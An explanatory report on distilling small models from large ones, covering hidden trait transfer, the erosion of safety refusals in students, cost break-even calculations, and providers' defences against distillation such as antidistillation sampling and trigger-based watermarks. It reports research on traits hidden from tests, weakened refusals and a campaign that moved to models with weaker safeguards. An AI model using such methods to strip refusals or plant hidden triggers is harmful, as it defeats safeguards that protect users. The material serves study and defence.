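For students that write text, a brand name shared with the teacher is a poor guide to the risk that the student will inherit the teacher's traits. A model with 7 billion parameters cannot have the same starting weights as one with 70 billion, even if the same company made both, unless the company cut the smaller model out of the larger one. In one set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. The risk is greatest when teacher and student are copies of the same model. This happens when a developer gives a small open-weight model a detailed instruction, collects its answers, and trains another copy to behave that way without the instruction. An inherited trait might also help a provider show where a student came from.

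Repeating the process weakens the trait but may not remove it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth students in 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned them. Two of the three teachers were chosen because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might lose the trait faster.

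The tenth students also showed that a test can miss a trait. When the researchers removed the model's standard opening instruction, these students completely stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the owl direction. A developer should therefore test a student with the instructions it will have in use, and with a few others.

### Whether refusals survive training

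A classifier that returns one of five labels cannot write harmful text, so it does not need to refuse anything, though its owner can still use it for harm. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A student that writes replies also needs this behaviour, but has it only if its base model already had it and further training preserves it, or if the student learns to refuse from the new data. A dataset of polite answers about flights, for example, contains no refusals to learn from.

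Training on harmless text can weaken a student's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three safety-trained students from larger models in their own families, using an ordinary set of instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with under the training format that weakened refusals most.

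| Student | HarmBench, before | After | SORRY-Bench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

The teacher did not always cause the increase. When Gemma trained on the same instructions without a teacher, its SORRY-Bench figure rose to 53.2%, slightly more than with one. Llama's HarmBench figure rose only to 22.5% without a teacher, so the teacher did contribute to that increase. Another training format limited Gemma's SORRY-Bench increase to about 3 points, so large safety losses are avoidable.

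*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) found almost no loss of safeguards when the teacher was an intact copy of the student. After training on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts, Llama 2 complied with 2% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5 with 6%, compared with 1% and 4% for their teachers. This is probably because training a model on its own answers changes it little.

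The researchers also weakened the teachers' refusals to different degrees and measured what share of the loss reached the students:

$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{weakened}}-S_{\text{intact}}}{T_{\text{weakened}}-T_{\text{intact}}}$$

*S* and *T* are the percentages of harmful requests with which the student and the teacher complied. The most weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92%, and its student with 60%, which gives *τ* = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61. For Llama, the highest *τ* was 0.32, and students were almost unaffected until their teacher had become very unsafe. All the training prompts were harmless, so a developer could not have found the problem by looking for dangerous questions in the data. With only 100 test requests, the exact ratios are uncertain, but the largest increases are well beyond the margin of error.

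Safeguards weakened less in the reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's output. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of these models with the ones DeepSeek had started from. Accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 76.17% to 74.00%, and additional safety training raised it to 83.12%. Claims that copied models have lost their safeguards therefore need to be checked for each model.

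Copying a teacher's refusals can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three students on a teacher's responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The students became easier to jailbreak. With only simple refusals in the training data, two of them became safer than before, by 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points, while Gemma 2 2B was still 7 points worse. All three also lost some ability in school mathematics. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that when models learned from teachers in other families, reasoning got worse in every pairing, although one of DeepSeek's students gained 25.3% in safety from Qwen3's answers.

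In Tang and Yen's experiments, later safety training on pairs of better and worse answers made students much safer. They refused more harmful requests and avoided harm more often, with little change in accuracy. But the training did not fully cancel the teacher's influence. Students of the risk-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the original teacher, at 39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen2.5 and 65.5% against 72.5% for Granite.

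If the travel company trains a model to write replies, it should test the model on the same harmful requests before and after training. It could also put a small filter in front of the model, but the filters that da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested missed too many harmful prompts to replace the model's own refusals.

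## What it costs and when a small model pays

A developer pays most of the cost of a student model before it sorts any real messages. Prompting the teacher costs almost nothing in advance but a little for every message, so which is cheaper depends mainly on the number of messages.

### The break-even number of calls

The developer has to generate the data, train the student and label some real messages for testing. Let *F* be the total of these fixed costs, *c<sub>L</sub>* the cost of sending one message to the large model, and *c<sub>S</sub>* the cost of running the small one on it. Each message the student handles saves the difference, so the student has paid for itself after *N* messages, where

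$$N=\frac{F}{c_L-c_S}$$

Suppose the travel company has a large model write 200,000 messages of 100 tokens each. At $10 per million output tokens, that costs $200. Training takes a few hours on a rented graphics processor (GPU), say $50. Two people each label the same 500 real messages. If each label costs $2, including the time to write guidelines and settle disagreements, the test set costs $2,000 and *F* is $2,250. With *c<sub>L</sub>* at $0.001 and *c<sub>S</sub>* at $0.00002, the small model breaks even at about 2.3 million messages.

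The test set makes up almost 90% of *F*. Generating 400 examples instead of 200,000 would cut the data cost to $0.40, but break-even would still be at 2.1 million messages. Long prompts can cost more than the generated text. If each of 200,000 prompts contains 2,000 tokens of seed examples, the input alone costs $800 at $2 per million tokens. Asking for several messages per prompt reduces this cost.

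A careful company would also test the large model on real messages before relying on it. If the company needs the test set either way, the student adds only $250 to its costs and breaks even after about 255,000 messages.

The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the student is one percentage point less accurate than the prompted model, and each extra mistake costs ten cents of staff time, the extra mistakes cost an average of $0.001 per message, which cancels the whole saving. If the student is more accurate, fewer mistakes add to the saving.

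Customers' messages change over time, so the company has to keep checking the student. Having two people label 100 new messages every quarter would cost $1,600 a year, as much as the student saves on 1.6 million messages. The prompted model needs checks too, but adding a category only requires editing the prompt, whereas the student needs new data and another training run.

### Current prices

The two costs per call in this example are realistic for early 2026. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three small BERT-type models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four classification tasks, using January prices. The small models cost $5 to $33 per million texts on a rented server without a GPU. The large models cost $192 to $2,702 per million, depending mostly on the length of the text and the number of examples in the prompt. The small models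 were trained on at least 25,000 human labels per task, so their accuracy doesn't show how well models trained on synthetic data would perform, but running costs do not depend on who labelled the training set.

Much cheaper hosted models are now available. The table uses the prices OpenAI listed in late September 2026. It assumes 350 input tokens and 5 output tokens per message, about what each film review needed in Valdes Gonzalez's study, and keeps *c<sub>S</sub>* at $0.00002.

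| Hosted model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per message | Break-even, *F* = $2,250 | Break-even, *F* = $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.00375 | 600,000 | 67,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.00075 | 3.1 million | 340,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0000375 | 129 million | 14 million |

The company should compare its student with the cheapest hosted model that passes its test. If that is Luna, very few companies have enough messages to save money with a student. For work that can wait, OpenAI's batch service halves Luna's price to slightly less per message than the student's, so the student never pays for itself. This assumes that Luna outputs only the label. If it generates 200 tokens of reasoning first, its cost rises to $0.00014 per message and break-even with the larger *F* falls to 19 million messages.

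### When the large model gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), who write for the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. After one year at that rate, *c<sub>L</sub>* in the original example would fall to about $0.00008. If the student's running cost stayed the same, break-even would rise from 2.3 million to about 40 million messages. If that cost also fell 13-fold, break-even would still be 30 million, because the cost of test labels and training would not change.

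The 13-fold rate is probably too fast for simple classification. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), draws on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Large models could sort reviews well years ago, so the slower rate probably fits that task better. At that rate, break-even after one year would be about 12 million messages. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a general fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, which is lower than Epoch AI's estimate.

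A company that builds its student today saves most on the earliest messages, before the large model gets cheaper. If it handles *V* messages a year and the price falls smoothly, it recovers its costs after *t* years, where

$$V\int_0^{t}\left(c_L\,13^{-s}-c_S\right)ds=F$$

In the original example, the large model becomes as cheap as the student after about a year and a half. By then the student has saved a total of $0.00035 for each message of yearly traffic, so the company needs at least 6.4 million messages a year to recover $2,250. If the large model's price falls 4.7-fold a year instead, the company needs at least 3.9 million.

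Customers get these savings only if they switch to newer models. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens when Valdes Gonzalez tested it in January 2026, and OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed it at that price in September. But GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20, and its successor costs half that. Switching also takes work, because the company has to test its prompt again.

### The cost of an idle machine

Valdes Gonzalez calculates the cost of small models by assuming that the server is always busy. At the prices in that study, the server costs about $137 for 30 days, whether or not messages arrive. If the travel company receives 100,000 messages in that time, each costs $0.0014 to process, more than the $0.001 for the large model in the original example. The company can avoid paying for an idle server by using a host that charges only for time spent on requests, or by running the student on a computer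 it already has.

Student models that write text usually need a GPU, which makes idle time more expensive. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a GPU rented around the clock breaks even with a hosted model only at 3.7 billion tokens a month if the hosted model is priced at $0.60 per million tokens, or 14.9 billion if it is priced at $0.15. Both volumes are well above what the single installation it tested could process. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) compares self-hosting with much more expensive hosted models. Running the open-weight model Mixtral was cheaper than some of them only above 1.5 to 2 requests per second. A calculation that ignored idle time had made it look cheaper at any level of traffic.

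Whether a consumer GPU saves money depends partly on how heavily it is used. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025), a small open-weight model on a $2,000 card broke even with the main commercial services within 0.4 to 3 months of heavy use. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a break-even time of 24 years (8,772 days) for the same type of card in one comparison at a million tokens a day. A million tokens is about 2,800 messages of the length assumed above, so many small firms would be closer to the second case.

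### Speed, privacy and independence

A small model can be worth using even when it saves no money, because it can respond faster. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that a small classifier took about 2 milliseconds per item on one consumer GPU, compared with 214 for a large model accessed over a network. The classifier was trained on labels from Qwen, an open-weight teacher. The two models ran on different hardware, and much of the difference probably comes from network delay, but people using the large model over a network would have to wait through that delay too.

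Small models are not always faster, though. On long film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez's RoBERTa model took a median of 622 milliseconds without a GPU, compared with 345 for GPT-4o and 235 for DistilBERT. On the shorter texts of the other tasks, all three small models were faster than both large ones.

Privacy can rule out hosted models. In a letter that NVIDIA published, a reader of one of its papers points out that banking secrecy and rules on personal data prevent many financial firms from sending data to outside models. A firm that runs its own student model keeps customers' messages in-house, but it also has to avoid sending them to an outside teacher during training. It can do this by generating data without real examples or by running an open-weight teacher on its own machines.

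A student also changes only when its owner changes it. Valdes Gonzalez notes that a provider can update a hosted model and alter its answers, while the owner of a small classifier can keep old versions and go back to them. The classifier also works offline.

A company gets these advantages only if it holds the model file. With OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples and OpenAI keeps the trained model. OpenAI has closed the service to new users, and existing customers can use their models only until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

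### Small models in use

The saving is clearest for systems that handle very large volumes. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a language model labels about a million items a day to measure how common certain content is on a platform. A cheap substitute extends the measurement to billions of daily views. It uses a table to convert scores from the platform's existing models into estimates of what the language model would decide, so no new student is trained. Even at GPT-6 Luna's price, a separate call for each of a billion views would cost $37,500 a day.

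Quality may limit smaller projects before cost does. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025) describes a public-sector classifier built with labels that a language model suggested and people reviewed. Of the versions tested, the one with added synthetic examples from a locally run model best balanced quality and cost, but its accuracy was only 67%.

Other companies keep both models and send only some requests to the expensive one. If the student tries every message and passes the hardest ones, a share *e* of the total, to the large model, the saving per message is (1 − *e*)*c<sub>L</sub>* − *c<sub>S</sub>*. With *e* at 20%, break-even in the original example rises from 2.3 to 2.9 million messages. *CascadeRec* (2026) reports a live trial of this approach in a recommendation system. Over more than a month, it cut the cost of running the models by about 10%, with no loss of quality detected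 so far. In offline tests, passing on 60% of requests used 40 to 50% fewer of the expensive model's tokens than passing on all of them, so savings in a live system can be much smaller than a test of the routing alone suggests.

### The case for small models in agents

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often by calling other software. One customer request can require dozens of calls to the model, so the cost per call matters more. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that models small enough to run on a consumer device should handle most of these calls.

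Belcak and colleagues base their argument on how little of a large model's ability most calls use. In a typical call, the model recognises a request or fills in the fields of a command, and its answer has to follow one fixed format, which a small model can learn through fine-tuning. An agent can also use different models for different calls, so the developer doesn't have to replace the large model everywhere. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

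Belcak and colleagues also propose a way to move an agent's calls from a large model to small ones. The developer records the agent's calls, removes private data, and groups the calls into recurring tasks. For each task, the developer fine-tunes a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 recorded examples, which takes a few GPU-hours, and repeats the process as usage changes. The large model's normal work supplies the training data at no extra charge, though its provider's contract may limit this use. They estimate that small models could take over 40 to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, but they based this on reading about the agents' tasks and did not test it.

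*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a home-automation agent that makes five kinds of model call. On four of them, the best all-round local model, Gemma 4 26B, showed no statistically significant difference from Claude Sonnet 5. On the fifth, writing code, it scored 80% and Sonnet 5 scored 100%. In a live trial, an agent that used the hosted model only for planning and coding completed 39 of 43 requests. An agent that used the hosted model for everything completed the same number, but the mixed agent did so at 28% of the price. With everything run locally, the agent completed 35.

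These were ordinary open-weight models, so training on the agent's own calls might improve them further. But the reported cost leaves out the local machine. The mixed system saved $1.77 over 46 requests, or about 4 cents each. At that rate, a $4,000 machine would pay for itself after roughly 100,000 requests, or more than nine years for a household making 30 a day. Some small models were also unsafe. One operated a device in 87% of cases where the user asked for something the building did not have.

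Belcak and colleagues concede that a shared large model is easier to keep in constant use than a specialised small one, and that firms often overlook the wages of maintenance staff. They call the economics an open question. NVIDIA has an interest in the answer, since it sells the hardware and develops small models. In a later article, NVIDIA describes using a mixture of models, with large ones kept for work that needs their general ability.

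Comparing prices per call also ignores the cost of failed tasks. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, count resources per completed task. If each of *n* steps costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent repeats failed tasks from the beginning, a completed task costs on average

$$C=\frac{n\,c}{p^{\,n}}$$

Setting the two models' costs equal gives the task length at which the large one becomes cheaper:

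$$n^{*}=\frac{\ln(c_L/c_S)}{\ln(p_L/p_S)}$$

For a small model that is right 95% of the time and a large one that is right 99% of the time at ten times the cost, *n*\* is about 56 steps. Siraj and Barbati's measurements of energy use show the same reversal. On 20-step tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. But on 100-step tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters used little more than a quarter as much as one with 1.7 billion.

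Even on shorter tasks, the large model may be worth its price. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), moving an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points for about 3 cents more per task. Each additional success therefore cost 10 to 19 cents, far less than a few minutes of an employee's time would cost.

Some failures come from the surrounding software and can be fixed without a bigger model. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) recorded 8,199 runs, almost all with open-weight models. In three-quarters of the failures they attributed to the model, the model had already used at least one tool. Five changes to the server let six models each pass 6 to 21 more of 30 tests, without changes to the models or prompts.

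The case for small models is therefore strong for short, frequent calls with a fixed format, and weak for long tasks and unfamiliar programming. The travel company's message sorter performs a single step, so errors don't accumulate as they do over a long task.

### Who can do this now

Sorting reviews or common customer requests doesn't require a frontier model at any step. ZeroGen trained useful students on text from a 2019 model, and Pecher and colleagues used an open-weight model. A frontier teacher is more likely to help with specialised subjects or output formats that weaker models get wrong. Even then, the developer needs it only while generating data. If GPT-6 Astra wrote all 200,000 messages in the example, the text would cost $1,000, or $500 through the batch service.

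An open-weight teacher is enough for most labelling and generation, and it is the practical choice for private data and for methods that use the teacher's full probabilities. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less.

A small firm can manage the remaining steps. It can rent a GPU for the training and run a DistilBERT-sized classifier on a laptop. Someone still has to write or adapt the training program, but platforms such as the one from Distil Labs can do much of that work. The firm has to supply people who know what its categories mean and can label the test messages, but they don't need training in machine learning.

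Training a small model for general reasoning costs far more than training one for a single task. The OpenThoughts researchers generated 1.2 million examples. If each contained 5,000 tokens, the text would cost $60,000 at $10 per million tokens, not counting training or failed experiments. A small firm would do better to download an existing reasoning model and pay only for examples of its own task.

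## What the large model's provider can detect, degrade or trace

A company that sells access to a large model has three ways to limit distillation. It can look for and block suspicious requests, change its answers so that student models learn less from them, or mark its answers so that it can later recognise models trained on them. Most of these methods are meant to stop rivals from copying frontier models, and they do much less against someone who wants to train a classifier for customer messages.

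### Detecting distillation from requests

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. An exchange is one request and its answer, and the accounts averaged about 670 each.

Shared payment methods and similar traffic at coordinated times connected the DeepSeek accounts. Metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Prompts that looked ordinary individually also became suspicious when repeated. Anthropic describes variations of one request for careful data analysis arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

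Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes more campaigns, by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The table compares the campaigns with two datasets from earlier sections.

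| Use of a large model's output | Examples or exchanges |
|---|---|
| Classifiers with two to ten classes (Pecher and colleagues) | 400 to 2,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign, February disclosure | over 150,000 |
| Training set of the reasoning model OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million |
| Moonshot's campaign, February disclosure | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's campaign, February disclosure | over 13 million |
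| Alibaba's campaign | over 151 million |

Even DeepSeek's campaign was 75 times the size of the largest classifier dataset. A developer can also ask for 20 messages per request, so 2,000 messages take 100 requests. At 100 tokens a message and 50 tokens a second, the teacher would finish them in just over an hour. A developer who follows ZeroGen and generates 200,000 messages would be easier to notice, but would still need only 10,000 requests from one honestly registered account.

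Repetition doesn't help a provider detect training when the developer only wants labels, either. The travel company sends the same instruction and list of categories with every message it asks a large model to sort. To train a student, it would send exactly the same requests and save the answers. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, notes that a provider cannot inspect what customers later do with its output.

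Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how much a provider can learn from requests alone, when payment and network data do not connect the accounts. Khilar took a public log of chatbot conversations and added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Some monitors looked for groups of accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in similar ways. Three versions of these, tested on 17 weeks of data not used in their design, caught campaigns built from a mathematics dataset in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none.

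The conditions favoured detection, because the 50 accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts monitored. On a service with 100,000 accounts they would make up 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable monitor at shares of 2.5% or below. The monitors also raised false alarms for other coordinated work. When a few accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions, as a company might to evaluate a model, one version raised the alarm in 87 to 88% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation.

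*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing whole windows of traffic, from one or several users, with ordinary traffic. In Khilar's earlier experiments, a test of this kind caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns but raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks.

Better statistics can't fully solve the problem. Suppose that in a share *π* of weeks, a group of honest customers sends requests with the same statistical pattern as a distillation campaign. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability *β* will also flag the honest group with probability *β*. Its false-alarm rate *α* is then at least *πβ*, so

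$$\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such honest groups appear in half of all weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch at most 2% of campaigns. For labelling, honest customers and distillers can send identical traffic, and companies use large models to sort messages every week. With *π* close to 1, the monitor would catch distillers only slightly more often than it raises false alarms.

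The number of requests a student needs also depends on what it can already do. In Khilar's tests, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gained 9.8 points on school mathematics from 100 examples, and no more from 900. A 360-million-parameter model that started at 3.5% was still improving at 10,000 examples. Distillers can disguise their traffic as ordinary use, but the campaigns that escaped every monitor gave this weaker model at most 42% of the gain from an undisguised campaign. Detection can therefore make it harder to teach a student a difficult new skill, but a task model usually starts from a pretrained model and learns something much easier.

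Refusing requests by subject works at any scale, if the provider can recognise the subject. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another of the seven companies, gave up trying to collect computer-security data from Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards interfered. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A provider could also refuse a request for as few as 400 examples to train an openly harmful classifier. But a request to sort political comments by opinion looks the same whether the customer is a polling company or a police force looking for dissidents.

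### Hiding and editing the reasoning

Reasoning traces are valuable training data, so providers of proprietary models have started to withhold them. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning, and the company's interface returns a coded reference instead of the full trace. Some campaigns still recovered full traces, and Anthropic has since added further protections.

Jiang tested how altering a teacher model's answers affects a student trained on them. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 10,000 prompts. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained either on those answers or on versions altered in one of nine ways. Removing the reasoning cut the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming score rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.9%, perhaps because a program already contains the logic of its solution. Paraphrasing the answers had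 no consistent effect. Replacing up to 30% of them with deliberately wrong ones made the student a little worse at conversation but barely affected its mathematics or programming.

The mathematics result probably overstates the benefit of hiding traces. Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%, and Jiang treats this drop as the harm to honest users. But the teacher had finished each problem before the program deleted anything, so the deletion may also have removed many final answers or left them in a form that the test did not recognise. The student would then have trained on the same damaged answers. It also ended up worse than before training, so a developer who tested it would have known to discard the data.

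*Antidistillation* methods leave a trace for the user to read but try to make it bad training data. Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling in 2025. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. Let *φ* be its parameters, *q<sub>φ</sub>* its token probabilities and *ℓ* its loss on the kind of problem the provider wants to protect. Training on a token *y* moves the parameters a small distance in the direction ∇log *q<sub>φ</sub>*(*y*), which changes the loss in proportion to

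$$s(y)=\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla\log q_\phi(y)\;\approx\;\frac{\log q_{\phi+\epsilon\nabla\ell}(y)-\log q_\phi(y)}{\epsilon}$$

The right-hand side compares two copies of the stand-in, one of which the provider has made slightly worse at the problems. If the worse copy considers a token more likely than the original does, training on that token should harm a student. The provider then draws each token from

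$$p'(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}$$

where *p* is the teacher's normal probability. A larger *λ* does more harm to the student but also moves the text further from what the teacher would normally write.

Later methods try to damage the teacher's answers less. DOGe, also from 2025, retrains the teacher's last layer. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher finish before changing anything. A small model then reduces the trace to a list of steps, a program merges some of them, and the teacher rewrites the result in dense, formal language with the original answer attached. The table shows the researchers' results on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

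| Defence | Teacher | Llama 3.2 3B student | Qwen2.5 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74 | 66.25 | 74.19 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.71 | 28.37 | 38.88 |
| DOGe | 91.81 | 61.87 | 72.79 |
| Editing by Li and colleagues | 90.74 | 19.02 | 11.24 |

Antidistillation sampling considerably reduced the students' performance, but it also lowered the teacher's score by 19 points. Editing the traces reduced the students' performance more and left the teacher's answers unchanged, though it roughly doubled the processing. A judge model rated the edited traces at most 6.2% less natural than the originals, compared with 27 to 47% less natural for antidistillation sampling. That rating may not capture the full loss to customers, because editing deliberately leaves out intermediate working that they may need to check an answer.

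*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to rewrite each trace. A program searches for the rewriting instructions that most harm several stand-in students. The best instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose, by about 22% on harder mathematics problems, because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. But the rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion, whereas a provider protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it.

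In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) deleted the sentences in a teacher model's reasoning that most influenced later steps, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks. The more sentences they deleted, the worse the students did, while the teacher's final answers stayed the same. The reasoning also became less readable. On harder mathematics problems, a judge model's overall rating fell from 4.62 to 4.34 after five deletions and to 2.56 after 30.

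Antidistillation sampling is also slow, because it has to run the stand-in for every token. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, instead train a small addition to the teacher in advance, which adjusts its scores for the next token. A batch of answers took 25.8 seconds with the unprotected teacher, 31.5 seconds with this adapter and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling. The adapter's protection was only slightly stronger. With settings that put the teacher's accuracy at about 79 to 80%, students scored 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling.

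Distillers can also process the text before training on it, with mixed results in tests. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing their rewritten traces made students even worse. Hartman and colleagues requested each answer four times and kept the longest, which helped students against antidistillation sampling but not against sentence deletion. Dao and colleagues removed the 20% of traces that the student's base model found least predictable. With the teacher at about 79%, this raised the student's score from 47.3% to 51.8% with the adapter but left it at about 50% with antidistillation sampling, which eliminated the adapter's small advantage at that setting.

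*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that whether such a defence works can be judged only after specifying what the distiller can do. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies further training as one way students can overcome these defences. A large fall in student accuracy therefore shows only that a defence works against the training method tested, and a determined company can try others.

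*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) targets distillation through many accounts. It correlates, across accounts, the random choices used to generate answers to similar requests, so each extra account gives a distiller less new information. Individual customers should notice no difference, including a developer who makes a small dataset from one account.

### Why labels are hard to protect

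Antidistillation changes the text around a correct answer. When a teacher model classifies a message, its whole answer is a label, so there is no surrounding text to change. If the message is "What would it cost to fly on Tuesday?", the useful reply is "price question", which is also what the student needs to learn. The provider can hide the teacher's reasoning and probabilities, but an ordinary classifier can train without them.

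A provider can't make its labels useless for training and still sell a reliable sorting service. If it deliberately returned wrong labels at random, the errors would hurt honest customers more than student models, which can average over similar messages. If it consistently mislabeled one kind of message, a student model would learn the error, but every honest customer who sends that kind of message would also get wrong labels.

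The provider has more ways to degrade the training data when the teacher also writes the messages, since it could make them less varied or less realistic. The experiments above cover mathematics, programming, exam questions and conversation, so they don't show how much such changes would harm a classifier. Paraphrasing alone would probably do little harm, judging by Jiang's results. Worse messages would also disappoint customers who want them for other purposes, such as testing a booking system.

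### Watermarks and tests of origin

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in a model's output. Some watermarks carry over to a student model trained on that output, so a provider can look for them in a suspected student. Ma and colleagues have their rewriter add to 10% of the traces an association between a secret trigger and a target. To test a model, the provider asks it about the trigger and checks whether the target appears in the answers.

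The table compares this method with four earlier ones. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of tests that detected the watermark in a student trained on marked text. The second is the percentage that falsely detected it in a model not trained on marked text. Each test used 20 questions.

| How the provider marks the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
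| Replaces words with chosen synonyms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
| Adds a wave pattern to token probabilities | 6 / 16 | 4 / 13 | 8 / 7 |
| Favours a chosen set of tokens | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 88 / 0 |
| Inserts a message directly | 100 / 2 | 52 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Rewrites traces to include a trigger and target | 100 / 2 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The synonym test is useless because it flags almost every model. The two methods that change token probabilities also cut the teacher's accuracy from 89% to about 70%. The trigger method worked well on all three students. The trigger was still detectable after three attempts to remove it, and each attempt made the students less accurate.

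Each figure comes from 100 tests that used different questions on the same few models, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would accuse an unrelated model. If the rate across models were 2%, a provider that screened 1,000 independently trained models would wrongly accuse about 20 of them. A provider therefore needs other evidence as well before making an accusation. The evidence Anthropic gave for naming the companies in February came mainly from accounts and request data.

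Even without a watermark, a provider can test whether a model was trained on its output by checking whether the model shares unusual mistakes or preferences with the teacher. Traits that pass between copies of the same model could be useful evidence, but they usually transfer much more weakly between different models. To measure the false-alarm rate, the provider would have to run the test on many models that never trained on its output. Some of those might still resemble the teacher because they learned from the same websites.

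Text watermarks of this kind do not work on a classifier that can only return one of five labels, because it cannot write the secret target. Ma and colleagues mention older watermarks that mark the labels or scores in tasks such as sentiment analysis. A provider could apply this idea to the travel company by mislabeling messages that contain a rare phrase, then checking whether a suspected classifier makes the same mistakes. But honest customers would receive some of the wrong labels, and the travel company's training messages might never contain the phrase. The provider would also need to send test messages to the classifier, which probably runs inside the company's own systems.

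### Open-weight teachers and offline students

When a developer downloads an open-weight teacher, the teacher's maker sees no requests, so it can't detect a campaign, ask for identification or close an account. It can't edit or hide the reasoning either, and the developer gets the full token probabilities. The maker can still build a defence or an identifying mark into the parameters before release, since DOGe and the adapter both work by changing the model. But the developer can remove a separate adapter, retrain the altered layer or choose another teacher. Pecher and colleagues made their classifiers with Llama, so developers don't need a proprietary provider to make the small datasets that are hardest to detect.

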